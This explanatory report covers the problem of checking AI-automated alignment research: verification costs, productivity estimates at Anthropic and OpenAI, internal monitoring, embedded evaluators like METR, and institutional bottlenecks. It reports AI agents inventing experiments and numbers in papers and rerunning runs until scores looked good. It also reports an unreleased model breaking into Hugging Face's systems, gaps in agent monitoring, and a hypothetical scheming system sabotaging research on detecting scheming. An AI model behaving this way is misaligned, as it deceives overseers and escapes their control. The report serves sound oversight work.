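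Human reviewers do much better if they can compare a paper with a record of what happened. In Welleck's *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished research direction and the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

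Someone reading only the paper could easily miss these errors, since an invented experiment can look just like a real one. The scientists had also decided in advance what a good answer needed, so a polished paper on an easier question could not pass. Both safeguards depend on people who know the subject well, but they take much less time than repeating the research.

Reviewers often lack the records they need to check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in AI and machine learning. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with execution traces, which record what a system did, or random seeds, the starting numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly. A reviewer who has only the code can rerun an experiment and get a different result without knowing whether the first was a mistake, a lucky run or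 the best of fifty. Epoch AI caught its agents repeating runs until they got a good score, but only because it had their transcripts.

Nine of the systems could use their own results to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues found that seven of these only reran things mechanically, and that the developers of an eighth claimed a real test but offered no outside check. The ninth, which did test its conclusions against physical measurements, predates language-model agents. These categories involve some judgement, and the survey's coders agreed less often about autonomy than about which files were available.

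Research reviewed by a model still has to be checked against outside evidence. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* compared an automated reviewer with human inspection and with review that had access to the files behind each paper. It concluded that the automated reviewer's verdicts could not be trusted on their own.

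A human reviewer is therefore most useful with a record to consult, enough knowledge to interpret it, and a standard that was set beforehand. The physicists had all three and still needed Astra to point out their errors. With a weaker model, they would more often have been right to trust their own answer.

### Where alignment research fits

Alignment research includes work that resembles each of these cases, and the cost of checking varies accordingly.

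| Alignment work | Similar case | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about debate, and security properties of software that confines agents | Machine-checked proofs | Whether the definitions fit real judges, agents and computers |
| Training methods that improve a score | An attack that anyone can try on a fresh key | Whether the score measures the failure that matters |
| Experiments on small models, used as evidence about Agent N+1 | The lattice attack and current standards | Whether the result holds for a different and more capable system |
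| Detailed explanations of why a model behaves as it does | A physics calculation without an answer key | Most of the reasoning, unless part of it can be tested |
| The overall safety assessment | A theory of quantum gravity | The conclusion itself, since nobody can safely run the decisive test |

Formal research benefits most from easy checking. A proof checker would probably have rejected the faulty early proof about prover-estimator debate, so three researchers would not have had to find the mistake themselves. It could not have shown whether real safety arguments are stable enough for the corrected theorem to apply. Proofs about software could also give developers strong assurance that an agent can't escape from its test environment through a memory error. They would be much less help in showing that the agent wouldn't try to escape, because nobody has a formal specification of good intentions.

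The lattice case is closer to what a developer faces with most experimental results, because even if the experiment is sound, people still have to decide what it implies for a system outside the tested range. CIRG could be confident despite a rough estimate because the attack was far from practical. A safety assessment may have no such margin. If a developer requires the risk of scheming to be below 1% and the evidence suggests it is 0.5%, an error of a factor of two could change the decision about whether to deploy.

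Most projects combine several kinds of work, and the part that is slowest to check then sets the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the labour in a project used to go into code, 40% into experiments and 30% into interpreting the results. Checking takes 1% of the original time for the code, 10% for the experiments and 60% for the interpretation. The total is

0.3 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.223,

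so output per researcher can rise about 4.5 times. If computers took over all the checking of code and experiments, the limit would rise only to 5.6. Halving the time people need to judge the interpretation would raise it to 7.5.

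## Human time, review and incentives at AI developers

People at AI developers already have more AI output than they can read. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

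Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by monitoring the pipelines the agents work in. This saves time, but people then see mostly what the tools show them.

Junior technical jobs now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's recruiting, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. This suits a company that needs people to evaluate work rather than produce it. But if researchers learn judgement by doing junior work, the company could later run short of people who can review what its agents produce.

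### What Claude took over

Claude took over nearly all of the coding on Anthropic's alignment team within a year. By the end of 2025, according to Leike, it could also run routine jobs mostly on its own, such as evaluating a model or training it further on a set of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had already passed the team's brainstorming interview, which tests research ideas. Passing it is weak evidence of research judgement, because much newer models did little better than chance in TASTE.

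Managers in the poll offered to give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools, which gives a rough idea of how much the tools raised productivity in late 2025. If a team with the tools can lose a tenth of its people and still do as much as the full team without them, each remaining person does about 1.11 times as much (1 ÷ 0.9). If it can lose a quarter, the figure is 1.33. These gains are modest for tools that write almost all the code, which suggests that researchers spent much of their time on other work. The poll was informal, though, and it measured managers' opinions of the tools rather than their teams' output.

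### How far to trust staff estimates

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. AI tools slowed them down by about 20%, but they believed the tools had sped them up by about 20%.

Those tools are now old, and newer trials have become harder to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers refused to join a follow-up because they did not want to work without AI. The trial probably lost the people AI helped most, which would make the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Trials can therefore understate the benefit of AI, even though surveys can exaggerate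 it.

In February 2026, Anthropic used a survey of its own staff to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including the survey itself.

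Later estimates from Anthropic were higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that the company's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's public report in August described a clear speedup of less than double, while a private version gave a less certain estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have inferred a lower figure.

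### An estimate from inside

METR later made its own estimate from inside Anthropic, where a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the benchmark analysis lowered its result from 1.9 to 1.4.

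METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.

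The estimate also concerns capabilities, so alignment research may have sped up by more or less. It would help to know how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and alignment research. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how computing power is allocated, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee agents. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures, but METR's assessment does not verify the allocation.

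### Who can stop a release

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, even if OpenAI does not plan to release those models.

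OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), one unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

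OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, separates research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. Before and during staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. The review before staff use matters most for the plan to automate alignment research, because Agent N+1 would start its research inside the company and a check made only before public release would come too late.

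A developer's internal monitoring can also have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that had monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production systems, but METR had not verified this.

In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators too (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could previously veto publication altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,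 Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions to that review. It has now given up the veto but can still require redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Check | What it covers | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety documentation | Whether a frontier training run should continue | OpenAI |
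| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Whether a model is ready for staff use, then for release | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight, under the 2025 framework |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and the company's safety practices | METR can publish, subject to redactions, and Anthropic decides what to do |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each assessor | Assessors can publish, subject to redactions and delays, and OpenAI decides what to do |

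Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company employees and acknowledges close social ties to others. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its October terms, which make it harder to suppress a report but don't let METR stop a release. METR disclosed that one member of its November assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

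Publication can still affect a decision if it comes early enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

### Whether institutions can keep up

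Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI systems are good enough to do it. This forecast assumes that AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as the systems become more powerful and more dangerous. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the forecast and argues that the main limit is institutional capacity, and that more intelligent systems will not remove it.

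A simple example shows why the two sides expect such different schedules. Suppose the amount of useful alignment research done each quarter doubles every quarter for two years. The final six months then account for 75% of the total and the final year for 94%, so the early work adds little. But if the developer can't absorb more than four times the first quarter's amount in any quarter, because it lacks reviewers, secure computers or people with authority to act on the results, the final six months account for only 30%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer with limited capacity can't leave most of the work until the end.

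METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At that pace, one team doing such assessments one after another could complete only two to four in 6 to 12 months. A developer could increase that number by bringing in more teams and giving them AI help, but it would first have to find qualified people and agree terms with them, and AI systems can't do all of that.

Institutional limits would be less worrying if they slowed capabilities research as much as alignment research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capabilities research from accelerating further over the next year. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well supported the finding is.

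### Whether companies will spend AI labour on alignment

A developer may have AI systems that can do alignment research, and people who can review it, yet assign most of them to other work. Critics of iterated alignment point out that AI companies already employ many capable human researchers and assign only a small minority to alignment. They see no reason to expect companies to divide their AI workers differently. A company with a rival only a few months behind can argue, with each new generation of models, that it must keep improving them to stay ahead.

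OpenAI's Superalignment team is a cautionary example, because the company reportedly never gave it the computing power it had pledged. Defenders answer that today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify a large shift in priorities, and that companies will behave differently when they are. Critics reply that a company planning to change its priorities later could show this by changing them somewhat now.

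A small share might also be enough. Suppose a company has 950 people on capabilities and 50 on alignment, and AI systems give both groups ten times as much labour. Alignment still gets 5%, but from workers who become more capable as the problem becomes harder. It could even gain ground, because capabilities research depends more on computing power, which doesn't grow just because there are more workers. If research output grows as

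(amount of labour)^*a*,

with an illustrative *a* of 0.55 for capabilities and 0.8 for alignment, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times as much capabilities research and 6.3 times as much alignment research. This helps only if people can review the extra alignment research, and if the alignment problem doesn't grow faster than the research does.

Safety work has to compete for other resources besides computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI paused many training and evaluation jobs until it could move them to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company gave priority to moving safety and alignment work. This decision was about which work to restart first and does not show how much the company spends on alignment overall.

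Good news about alignment can also reduce the effort people put into it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. If he is wrong, the field will have lost people partly because its early results were encouraging.

### Shortages that money may not fix in time

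Carlsmith lists several practical ways in which automated alignment research could fail even if the AI systems are not scheming.

- **Data.** Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. The small number of usable comparisons in TASTE shows how scarce such data can be.
- **Effort.** Turning a capable model into a good alignment researcher takes tedious work that somebody has to choose to do.
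- **Time.** A developer might build a trustworthy automated researcher too late for it to finish the work.
- **Investment.** The company might give the work too little computing power, money, staff or attention from its leaders.

Carlsmith has no clever answer to these problems. Developers have to do the work and make time for it, which may require them to slow down capabilities research.

He is more hopeful about evaluation, because developers have strong commercial reasons to pay for better ways to judge AI output. A company that wants to sell AI systems for science or engineering has to find out whether their work is any good, and so do its customers. Difficulty judging AI output can also slow the automation of capabilities research. Alignment researchers could use many of the methods developed for these purposes.

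Some of this spending has already begun. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. The company introduced it after its own models caused a serious incident, so fear of another may have mattered as much as demand from customers.

Carlsmith sees limits to what commercial demand can do for alignment research. Mistakes in most other fields do less harm, so methods good enough for a commercial product may not be good enough for alignment. Conceptual alignment research may also be harder to judge than anything customers pay for. If developers automate capabilities research well before other sciences, better evaluation could arrive after much of the time for alignment work has passed. And a scheming system could do honest work in chemistry, which customers would reward, while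 sabotaging research on detecting scheming.

Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.
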